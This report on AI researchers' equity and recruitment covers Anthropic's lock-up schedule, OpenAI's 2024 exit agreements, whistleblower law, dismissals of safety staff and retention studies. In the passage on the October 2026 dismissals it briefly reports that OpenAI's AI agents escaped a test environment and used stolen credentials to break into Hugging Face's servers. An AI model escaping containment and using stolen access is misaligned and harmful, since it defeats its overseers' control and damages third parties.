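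Whether a leaver faces an exercise deadline depends on the type of award. Someone who holds only RSUs or OpenAI's profit participation units (or the stock that replaced those units) has nothing to exercise. Anthropic staff may hold options, RSUs or shares, according to Aspiriant, and former xAI staff may hold options that now cover SpaceX stock. Press coverage does not give these companies' current exercise deadlines for leavers. An older grant may also have a different deadline from the company's standard one, so the recruiter should ask for the date in the candidate's option agreement.

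### What Anthropic's listing changed

A stock market listing lets employees sell shares without relying on the company to arrange a buyer. They usually have to wait until a lock-up period ends. The lock-up prevents many insiders from selling at once and pushing down the price.

Existing stockholders supplied only 23.6 million, or 2.4%, of the 980 million shares initially sold in Anthropic's offering (Anthropic, 2026). The banks that ran the offering then bought another 147 million shares from the company, which brought the total to 1.127 billion.

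Employees could start selling separately when trading began on 19 November. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports from the prospectus that up to 315 million shares became eligible for sale that day. These shares belonged to current and former employees and consultants, and to directors and officers other than the founders. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the filing capped this first release at 10% of the group's locked-up securities. Dina's *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (2026) also reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares.

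The first-day rule put current and former employees in the same group, so someone who had already left Anthropic for a government institute could also sell that day. In OpenAI's 2024 sale, former employees ranked behind current ones.

The lock-up then lifts in stages. The table gives the dates and maximum amounts that MarketWatch takes from the prospectus.

| Release date | Shares released (maximum) |
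|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

After that, more shares become available roughly every two weeks following each earnings report, until the whole lock-up ends about a year after the listing. The December to February releases also include Class N shares, which Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes as belonging mainly to strategic business partners. An employee therefore can't work out from the table how many of their own shares they may sell on each date.

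Most of the locked-up stock will stay locked for some time. The agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that may come from options, RSUs and convertible notes. The releases in the table add up to 3.3 billion shares, just over a fifth of the total. A researcher who plans to buy a house with the proceeds before moving to a lower salary needs to check their own release schedule.

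If the researcher with 75,000 vested shares could sell 10% of them on the first day, those 7,500 shares would be worth about $836,000 at the opening price of $111.50 but $729,000 at the close. By the end of the next day, at $88.30, they would be worth $662,000. A seller in a tender offer knows the price in advance, whereas a seller after a listing can choose when to sell, subject to the lock-up, but has to accept the market price.

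The first releases could also help people with options. Someone who resigns from Anthropic in mid-December with three months to exercise their options has until mid-March, and all the dated releases will have passed by then. They may be able to sell enough shares to pay the purchase price and tax, depending on how many of their shares each release covers, including those they get by exercising options after they leave.

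Besides the lock-up, securities law and the company's insider trading policy also restrict selling, according to *shares eligible for future sale*, the law firm Cooley's template for this part of a prospectus. Such policies typically let staff trade only in certain windows, when they are less likely to know important facts that investors don't. In 2026 Anthropic considered making ordinary employees sell through trading plans that fix sales in advance, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

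Leaving may free a researcher from the company's trading windows, but insider trading law still applies. If a shared body asks the researcher to test Anthropic's unreleased models, they may learn facts that make it illegal to sell their shares until those facts are public. A new recruit who wants to sell soon should start on other work or set up a trading plan before seeing any confidential results.

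SpaceX staff, including those who came from xAI, are further along in being able to sell their shares. The company's first lock-up release, in August 2026, more than doubled the number of shares available to the public. Another 12.9 billion shares are due to be released by mid-2027.

### Leaving Anthropic or OpenAI now

Since the listing, vested equity is largely no longer an obstacle for someone who resigns from Anthropic today, and they can use it as savings. The researcher with 75,000 vested RSUs can leave with shares worth $6.2 million at the offer price and sell them in stages while working somewhere else. They still lose the 125,000 unvested units, worth $10.4 million at the same price, on their last day of employment. A shared body doesn't need to replace the vested shares. At most, it may have to help the researcher through a few months until they can sell enough of them.

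OpenAI staff will have to wait longer to sell their shares freely. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that the chief executive called September an "ill-advised moment to go public." By 1 December, the IPO was expected in the first half of 2027. If OpenAI then imposes a lock-up as long as Anthropic's, staff could be unable to sell some vested shares until 2028.

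Until the listing, a researcher who leaves OpenAI will normally need another tender offer to turn vested stock into cash. If the company announces one before the researcher has resigned, it is safest to sell before starting the new job. A shared body can make that possible by delaying the start date, which may lose it a few weeks of the researcher's time but costs no money.

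## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements

Until May 2024, researchers who left OpenAI could lose their vested equity as well as their unvested equity. To keep what they had already earned, they had to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI says it never took back anyone's vested equity (a *clawback*), but most leavers signed rather than risk it.

Under terms like these, refusing to sign would have raised the possible loss for the researcher in the worked example from $10.4 million to $16.6 million, because the vested units would also have been at risk.

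### How the exit papers worked

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, made the terms public in two reports. The first, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), came out on 17 May 2024, days after the resignations of the two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It described an exit agreement with a lifelong *non-disparagement clause*, a promise not to criticise the company. Leavers also couldn't acknowledge that the agreement existed. According to the passage that Willison (2024) quotes from the report, people who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Those who signed therefore remained at risk for as long as they held units.

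Piper's second report, on 22 May, published the papers themselves. The procedure went like this:

1. The researcher resigned and lost all unvested units, as at most companies.
2. OpenAI sent a separation letter, which gave anyone with vested units 60 days to sign a general release or lose them. A general release gives up the signer's right to bring legal claims against the company.
3. The release included the non-disparagement and confidentiality terms, so nobody could keep their units just by giving up legal claims.
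4. If the researcher didn't sign, the founding documents of the company that held staff equity provided for the vested units to disappear.

Those founding documents went further than the letter. They let OpenAI, at its "sole and absolute discretion", reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed. They also let it choose who could take part in tender offers.

Some people had much less than 60 days in practice. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. One departing employee asked for another week to get legal advice, but OpenAI insisted on the seven-day limit. It warned another, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing could affect their equity.

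A third leaver declined the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then switched to a different threat, writing in the new papers that anyone who didn't sign would be excluded from future tender offers. Staff could realistically sell their profit participation units only in those offers, so this leaver would have kept the units but might have waited years to sell them.

The exit agreements offered departing employees nothing for signing except equity they had already earned. Contract law usually requires each side to give something new, so a court might have refused to enforce the employee's promises. But an employee could only find out by risking the equity. In a comment to Vox, repeated by Business Insider, the employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

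### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to develop AI responsibly. In a statement published that June, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #8*, he wrote that the paperwork and his exchanges with the company made it clear that he would lose his vested equity after 60 days if he didn't sign.

He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical, and the company accepted his decision. The New York Times put the equity at about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

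Because Kokotajlo refused to sign, he could talk about the exit terms, while people who had signed couldn't confirm that there were any. That probably helps explain why a provision dating from 2019 stayed out of the news for five years. His refusal also gives some idea of how strong the pressure to sign was. A shared safety body hoping to hire people who had left on these terms would have found few who were both free to criticise OpenAI and sure of keeping their equity.

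### What Sam Altman knew

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X the day after the first report. In the post, quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said he hadn't known about it but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the team had noticed the provision about a month earlier.

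Piper's second report showed that Altman had signed the equity company's founding documents on 10 April 2023. The signature page had three signatures, all his. Kwon and the head of human resources had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. OpenAI didn't directly answer Vox's question about how the clauses got into the founding documents without Altman's knowledge. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that he did know.

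In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a judge to let them comment on Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Fortune, 2025). One of them, Todor Markov, made the accusation in court, declaring that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but he had been at OpenAI during the dispute.

The signatures prove that Altman had the chance to read the clauses, but not that he read them, since chief executives sign many long legal documents that others have drafted. Nobody has produced an email in which he approved the policy, or a witness to a conversation in which he did. Nor has anyone publicly contradicted his statement that OpenAI never cancelled vested units. But that statement doesn't cover barring owners from sales, which OpenAI could do to make their equity nearly worthless to them without cancelling it.

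If Altman's account is true, a clause worth millions of dollars to individual employees was in company documents for years without the chief executive noticing. Whether or not he knew, a recruiter can't rely on reassurance from a manager or a human resources department instead of reading the documents.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI apologised and announced changes within a week of the first report. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the ones they had signed, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. It told former staff in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. This meant that Kokotajlo would keep his units.

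| Old term | What OpenAI changed in 2024 | What could still affect a leaver |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of vested units for refusing to sign | Promised never to cancel vested units | Wording of the equity documents themselves |
| Lifelong ban on criticism | Dropped it and released most former staff | Mutual agreements |
| Exclusion from tender offers | Promised equal access in June | Priority for current staff, as in the December sale |
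| Duty to keep company secrets | No general release | Limits on what a leaver can tell a new employer |

thezvi objects that OpenAI had said only that it did not intend to enforce the old agreements, which is weaker than revoking them. The point has some force, because a company can change its intentions. OpenAI's public statement did speak of releasing people, however, and former staff have since criticised the company openly. The twelve who went to court in 2025 would have risked their equity under the old terms.

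On 4 June 2024, thirteen people, eleven of them current or former OpenAI staff, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn*, calling on all frontier AI companies to go further. They asked companies not to ban criticism about risks or punish it by interfering with vested equity, and to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously.

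The most contested request in the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" was that employees be free to share confidential information about risks with the public, without retaliation, if other channels had failed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied that this would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary, and that such leaks could themselves be dangerous. He thought a right to discuss risks without revealing confidential material would have been enough.

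A shared safety body needs recruits who can criticise a former employer, but it also needs companies to trust it with unreleased models and security details. The simplest way to meet both needs is to refuse non-disparagement terms and accept reasonable confidentiality terms. A researcher could then say that a company's safeguards are weak, as long as the evidence comes from the body's own tests or from public information.

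### The whistleblower complaint and later laws

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to government payments to whistleblowers. They also said that the non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

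An SEC rule forbids anyone, including a private company, from obstructing a person who wants to report a possible breach of securities law. Even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can break the rule. However, the rule covers only securities violations, and a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous may have none to report. *A Right to Warn* complained that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal acts, while many AI risks were not yet regulated.

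California partly filled this gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of frontier models from using contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks, and from retaliating against those who do. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports.

The protection is narrower than its publicity suggested. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final law protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include most safety researchers, but an engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else may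 not qualify.

SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of a federal agency, so it would probably qualify. The UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit evaluator METR don't appear to. A researcher's legal protection for the same warning could therefore depend on which shared body receives it.

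The law could help someone whose company cancels their vested units because they made a protected report, since that would presumably be retaliation. It does not help a researcher who loses unvested units through an ordinary resignation.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would offer more protection. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and companies couldn't use employment agreements to make workers waive the rights it grants. A worker who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement, double back pay and damages. For someone with a large unvested grant, reinstatement could be the most valuable of these remedies if vesting resumed. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first, so a recruiter can't count on it when making an offer.

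### Why non-disparagement matters to a shared body

Suppose a researcher leaves OpenAI on the old terms and joins a government institute. The institute tests an OpenAI model and finds that its safeguards fail. If the researcher signs the report, OpenAI could treat it as disparagement and cancel the researcher's vested units. The researcher could avoid this risk by staying off the project, but the institute would then lose the help of the person who knows most about how OpenAI builds its models.

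The confidentiality terms would make this harder to manage. The researcher couldn't tell the institute why they wanted to avoid the project, because mentioning the agreement would break it. The institute would then be unable to notice the conflict or disclose it to its readers. Favourable findings would carry no such financial risk, so the researcher would have an incentive to write a kinder report. No public example of this is known at a shared body, though these terms would have made one hard to spot.

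Ordinary shares can also create a financial conflict, but an institute can usually ask about them and decide what to do. It can't decide how to handle a non-disparagement agreement that the candidate is forbidden to disclose. This is a good reason for a shared body to make every offer conditional on the candidate being free to disclose any such agreement.

### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI's promise not to cancel vested equity gives little security to current employees with unvested equity. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information.

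Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a serious incident that July. The company's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. METR published its report in late August (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

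Korbak says OpenAI told him in a meeting, but never in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his reply: "Talking to METR was my job." Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

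Korbak, Wang and Balesni defended themselves in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still changing while Korbak worked on it, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning readable by humans. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed.

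OpenAI rejects the fired researchers' account. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it says a thorough investigation found that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It denies firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it didn't connect the decision with METR or Hugging Face.

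The public evidence isn't enough to choose between these accounts. OpenAI hasn't published its investigation's findings, and most of the details of specific events come from the people it dismissed. Korbak's account could be accurate but omit something OpenAI considered a serious breach. OpenAI could also have found a real policy violation and punished it more harshly because of whom he was talking to.

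California's law may not help Korbak much even if his account is complete. METR is a private nonprofit, so what he told it doesn't appear to count as a protected report under SB 53. If he had raised the same concerns with a manager or a federal agency, he might have a stronger claim.

The case matters to shared bodies, although none of the three was moving to one when OpenAI dismissed them. An evaluator depends on people inside the company to explain how a system works and where to look for problems. Those people may share less if they think they could lose their jobs and several million dollars of equity over a frank conversation. The three former employees, who are not neutral witnesses, say that their colleagues are already afraid to speak. A shared body could reduce the danger by getting the company's written permission for what employees may discuss.

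### What dismissal does to equity

Neither the letter nor Chan's report mentions the three researchers' equity. Under ordinary terms, they would have kept their vested units and lost their unvested units on the day they were dismissed. A company doesn't need a clawback clause for this, because unvested equity depends on continued employment.

Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025, so she had been back for nine to 21 months. On an even four-year schedule, 56% to 81% of a joining grant would still have been unvested. If the grant was worth $1.5 million a year, OpenAI's average stock-based pay in 2025, the unvested part would have been worth $3.4 million to $4.9 million at grant-date prices. Her actual grant could have been much smaller or larger.

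An earlier dismissal shows how unvested equity can give a company bargaining power. In April 2024, The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team. Aschenbrenner later gave his side in a podcast interview, which thezvi summarises. He had sent the board a memo about weak security, and says OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he hadn't sent it. OpenAI's official reason for the dismissal was that he had shared confidential information in a planning document. He says he had removed the confidential parts before sharing it.

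OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner shortly before his vesting cliff, when he was due to receive equity worth nearly $1 million. It offered him the equity if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. A promise to respect vested equity would not have protected him, because he had no right to the units under the vesting schedule. It would have protected Kokotajlo, who had faced losing units he had already earned.

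Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI had ended its vesting cliff, a change that reduces this kind of leverage over new staff. But most of a recent recruit's grant is still unvested, and the company could offer to restore some or all of it in return for signing an exit agreement.

Dismissal can also threaten vested equity. Many stock plans cancel even vested options when a company dismisses someone for "cause", which usually means serious misconduct. Some define cause broadly enough to include any breach of a confidentiality policy. OpenAI's old equity documents went further, allowing the company to cancel the vested units of anyone it dismissed. A candidate would have to check whether its present documents contain a similar power, especially after the 2025 conversion of older units into common stock.

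### Clauses to check before a researcher moves

The candidate should check the grant agreement, equity plan, employment contract and any exit papers for these terms, ideally with an employment lawyer and before resigning, while it is still possible to negotiate or stay.

- Any condition that makes vested equity depend on signing a release, and the deadline for signing.
- Any power to cancel vested equity or buy it back below its market value, including if the holder joins a "competitor". The definition of that word shouldn't cover the shared body.
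- The definition of "cause", and what happens to vested and unvested equity after a dismissal for cause.
- Any right to exclude former staff from tender offers, or to rank them behind current staff.
- Any non-disparagement clause, including a mutual one. The candidate needs to know how long it lasts, whether it allows critical findings in professional work, and whether they may tell the shared body about it.
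- The confidentiality terms, with their exceptions for regulators and other public authorities. A foreign institute or a nonprofit may need a separate written exception.

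## How far unvested pay keeps researchers in place

A researcher could turn down $10 million from a shared body to replace lost equity because they want to keep working with the newest models, so a recruiter needs some idea of how much the money matters before paying it. Economists have measured how vesting affects resignations among executives and ordinary employees. No comparable study of AI researchers seems to exist, so the evidence about them comes mostly from individual cases.

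### When companies let options vest early

The strongest evidence comes from a change in American accounting rules. In December 2004, a standard called FAS 123-R required companies to count stock options as an expense, including unvested options granted years earlier. A company could avoid the charge on those older options by letting them vest before the rule took effect. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, studied 723 companies that did this. Their chief executives' options vested 19 months sooner on average, which let a chief executive who resigned keep an extra $0.8 million, about a year's equity pay.

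Companies that chose early vesting might have differed from others in ways that also affect resignations, so the study relied on the timing of the deadline. A company whose financial year ended between June and December had to act in 2005, while one whose year ended between January and May had until 2006. The companies had set their financial year-ends years before. Departure rates in the two groups were similar until the rule took effect, then jumped in the first group and, a year later, in the second.

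The study estimates that when the share of options vesting early increased by one standard deviation, voluntary departures rose from 5% to 21.2% among chief executives and from 8.8% to 21.3% among a wider group of top executives. Chief executives were more likely to leave if they would otherwise have waited a long time for their options to vest, or if their unvested options were especially valuable.

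An earlier draft of the paper, by Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2015), includes a check using outside directors, who held little unvested equity and did not leave more often. The draft also estimates the rise in departures among top executives at 8% to 16%, well below the later figure, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

### Vesting mostly delays departures

For ordinary employees, the effect is smaller and wears off. Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018), in *The Option to Quit*, tracked staff turnover at companies that granted options to much of their workforce, typically with three-year vesting. Turnover fell by about two percentage points a year while the options were vesting. It fell only if the stock market had done well since the grant, which suggests staff were staying for the money.

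In the fourth year, when the options had probably vested, 87% of the earlier reduction in departures reversed. A company of 1,000 people would have about 60 fewer departures over the first three years, then about 52 extra in the fourth.

Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, used individual employee records to study resignations in the weeks around vesting dates. Option holders were 88% to 239% more likely to quit shortly after vesting. If 1% of them resigned in a normal month, about 1.9% to 3.4% would resign just after a vesting date. The options delayed departures by an estimated three to five months. The effect appeared only for voluntary departures and grew with the value of the options.

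A shared body can accept a delay of that length. A candidate who declines in January may accept in May, so keeping an offer open past the next vesting date is worthwhile. With yearly top-up grants, several short delays could add up to a long stay with their current employer, though these estimates don't show how long.

Companies also seem to use vesting mainly to keep employees from joining rivals. *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (Lie and Que, 2020) examines a legal doctrine that lets a company block a former employee from joining a competitor if the new job would inevitably reveal trade secrets. When state courts adopted the doctrine between 1992 and 2005, companies there granted fewer options to executives and ordinary staff. The cut was larger at companies that spent heavily on research. Florida, Michigan and Texas later dropped the doctrine, and grants to staff rose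 again.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, rejects that doctrine and refuses to enforce most non-compete clauses, so vesting is one of the few tools companies there have left to keep researchers. A shared body doesn't sell a competing model, so a company might be more willing to let researchers keep their grants if they move there than if they join a rival. The company could still object if a researcher's new colleagues came from other AI companies.

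### Do the findings apply to AI researchers?

The studies make it likely that unvested equity keeps some AI researchers in their current jobs. But a recruiter can't use the studies to estimate how many would move if leaving didn't mean losing that equity.

Early vesting let the chief executives keep about one year's equity pay, while the researcher in the worked example would forfeit $10.4 million, more than ten years of new grants at $1 million a year. That ought to give the researcher a stronger reason to stay. But this researcher already has vested shares worth $6.2 million, and someone with that much money may not change their plans for more.

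A researcher's destination probably matters more than their unvested pay. Some executives who left could expect well-paid jobs elsewhere, but a researcher who joins a government institute gives up unvested equity and also accepts a much lower salary with no new equity. If equity vested early, more researchers would therefore probably leave for rivals than for shared bodies.

Researchers at safety-minded companies may also be less concerned than most about losing unvested equity. Jochem and colleagues note in a 2015 draft that earlier studies had found no link between unvested equity and executive turnover. One possible reason is that people who don't mind forfeiting equity are more willing to join companies with long vesting periods. Similarly, a company that attracts staff who would resign on principle could have both large unvested grants and frequent resignations.

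### Researchers who left anyway

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he told Axios staff must stay six months before any equity vests. The size of his grant isn't public. On a standard four-year schedule, an eighth of a grant vests at six months, so if his had been worth $4 million, staying two more months would have brought him $500,000.

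Coxon plainly cared more about leaving than about the next instalment. But he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he wasn't giving up all his wealth. He had also joined Anthropic around May 2026, when investors already valued it at close to its listing price, and his grant had little time to grow. His decision is weak evidence of what a colleague who joined in March 2025 would do, because that colleague could have forfeited up to ten times as much for every dollar originally granted.

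Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him and stayed. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Unvested equity could explain why people with the same worries made different choices, but so could a belief that they can do more good inside the company.

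Other researchers have left AI companies to do safety work without company pay. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and founded METR. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. In September 2026, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google moved into independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

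Mills assumes that the researchers who left Google over safety had stock that was already vested. That may be true of the grants they received on joining, but anyone who also received yearly top-ups would still have lost some unvested stock. None of these researchers has published how much they lost.

These cases show that a shared body can recruit senior people without replacing their equity, but not how often, because researchers who turn down a government job seldom announce it. If an institute approached 50 people and hired two, the public would usually hear only about the two. A list of refusals would be far more informative, but no shared body has published one.

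### Why rivals can hire them

Researchers who leave a company forfeit their unvested equity, but a rival company can replace it with money or equity of its own, called a *make-whole payment*. A grant of $10.4 million would have added only 0.4% to OpenAI's stock-based pay for the third quarter of 2026, even if the company had recorded all of it in that quarter. At a government institute, the same sum would pay one researcher's salary for decades.

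In 2025, companies competed for researchers with much larger offers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that packages for the most sought-after people reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and that researchers also won favourable vesting schedules. That June, while Meta was recruiting for a new superintelligence lab, OpenAI's Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior recruits got offers like that. Within weeks, several OpenAI researchers had joined Meta.

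Nobody has published a breakdown of these packages, so it is unclear how much of each one replaced forfeited equity and how much was a raise. The difference matters little to the recruit, because a $100 million offer covers a $10 million loss either way.

A rival's make-whole grant normally has its own vesting schedule, so a researcher who moves from one AI company to another again has unvested equity, perhaps more than before. A shared body that failed to recruit the researcher from the old employer will face the same difficulty at the new one.

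Researchers can also leave to found start-ups. Chila and Devarakonda (2024) argue that stock options for ordinary staff reduce moves to other employers but increase the number of employees who start companies. A founder gives up unvested equity too, but owns a large share of a company that might become valuable, which a shared body can't offer either.

Unvested pay mainly hinders employers that can't match what a researcher would lose by leaving. The cases of Irving and Barnes suggest that shared safety bodies can still recruit, but from a smaller group: people with little left to vest, people already rich enough not to care, and people with a strong personal reason to go. A recruiter with no money for make-whole payments should start with them.

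### Other reasons to stay

Access to computing power and unreleased models may do as much as equity to keep safety researchers at AI companies. Someone who studies how a frontier model forms its plans needs to see inside the model, and may need thousands of specialised chips to run experiments. The UK institute can test some models before release and use a national supercomputer, but a company employee works with the newest model every day. Replacing a researcher's shares does not replace this access, though a better access agreement with the companies might.

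Researchers may also stay because they have influence. Curi describes top researchers who have changed company policy by objecting to it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Staff say they also helped push the company to work with state lawmakers on regulation, and OpenAI recently backed an auditing bill in California. OpenAI says its policy positions follow from what it sees in its own technology, so the researchers may be overestimating their influence.

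This kind of influence can disappear quickly. Curi's article appeared the day after news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. A researcher who stays to have influence might become much easier to recruit after losing an internal argument, even if their grant is still worth the same.

Some researchers fear that their skills would be outdated after two years at an institute. They could be right, because methods change within months and much of the best work at AI companies stays unpublished. But a spell in government need not end a company career. Jasmine Wang returned to OpenAI after leading a team at the UK institute. An institute could ask former staff like her to talk to candidates.

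Plans to give money away can make researchers more reluctant to forfeit unvested equity. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's early employees came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and time. A donor can usually find another project to fund, so each extra million stays more useful than it would to someone who wants money for houses and holidays.

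If the researcher in the worked example intends to donate all of the unvested equity, the $10.4 million would pay, before tax, for 26 years of work by safety researchers earning $400,000 a year. To justify leaving, the researcher would have to believe that their own work at the shared body over the two and a half years the equity takes to vest was worth more than those 26 years of other people's work. Some senior researchers might reasonably believe this, particularly if suitable people are scarcer than money. Many others would conclude that they should stay and donate.

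A higher salary would not address the concern of a candidate who planned to donate their unvested equity. A secondment that kept the equity vesting would let them work at the shared safety body and still make the donation.

Researchers also disagree about whether leaving helps. Nolan quotes Adler as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". A researcher with that view would need little persuading to leave, while one who thinks the most careful company has to stay at the frontier might refuse a job elsewhere at any salary.

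### Will Anthropic's listing prompt departures?

Palazzolo published *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day Anthropic listed its shares. Employees who can now sell their shares no longer need a large salary, so some may retire, start companies or take work they care about more.

Bernstein (2011), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, gives the prediction some support. He compared technology companies that went public with others that applied to list but then withdrew. Stronger companies might be more likely to go ahead, which could bias a simple comparison, so he used the movement of the NASDAQ, a technology-heavy American stock index, in the two months after each application. A fall in the index made companies more likely to withdraw but had no obvious connection with how their inventors would behave over the next five years.

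Inventors at companies that listed were 18% more likely to leave in those five years. Those who left had more frequently cited patents than those who stayed, while the reverse was true at companies that withdrew. If the same happened at Anthropic, the people who left would include some of those a shared body most wants.

Bernstein's study doesn't show whether researchers would move to a shared safety body, because he counted a departure only when an inventor later filed a patent at another company. Anyone who joined a government institute and stopped patenting would not have been counted as leaving.

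Bernstein also couldn't settle why the inventors left. Andrews (2013), in an account of the research for Stanford's business school, mentions sudden wealth as one explanation. Another is that managers become more cautious when their company is listed, which makes the work duller. Inventors were less likely to leave companies whose chief executive also chaired the board and so had more freedom to ignore investors. Bernstein thinks this supports the second explanation, but he doesn't rule out the first. If caution makes researchers leave, a shared body could attract them by offering ambitious research, and their wealth would matter less.

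The listing could also make researchers less likely to leave Anthropic, because they would forfeit more if the share price rose. Aldatmaz and colleagues' finding about rising markets suggests that it would have this effect. A sharp fall in the price might make researchers easier to recruit than the listing did.

The few known departures fit the prediction poorly. Cat Wu, who led product work on Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had joined OpenAI by 5 November, two weeks before the listing. TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮* counts three senior departures from the Claude Code team in a fortnight. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the team, announced that he was leaving and was later reported to be joining OpenAI too. Sina's *Anthropic刚上市就遭 “失血”！Claude Code核心再传跳槽OpenAI* (2026) traces that report to an X account that tracks staff moves, so it may be wrong.

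Wu left before the listing could have made her shares easy to sell, and OpenAI could afford to replace whatever she forfeited. Moves by product staff to a competitor are also weak evidence of whether safety researchers would join an institute. No reports have yet described large numbers of researchers leaving Anthropic for shared safety bodies.

On 5 December it was too early to expect a rise in interest, because only 16 days had passed and most employees' shares were still locked up. A person who needs savings before accepting a lower salary may well wait until they have sold enough shares. A recruiter should look for a rise after the larger share releases in early 2027, and should not conclude from low interest in December that the prediction has failed.

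### How a recruiter can separate the causes

The simplest test is to let successful candidates choose their own start dates and compare those dates with their vesting schedules. If many resign in the week after a large instalment vests, the money matters to them. Candidates lose nothing by taking part, and the test resembles the method Gong and colleagues used.

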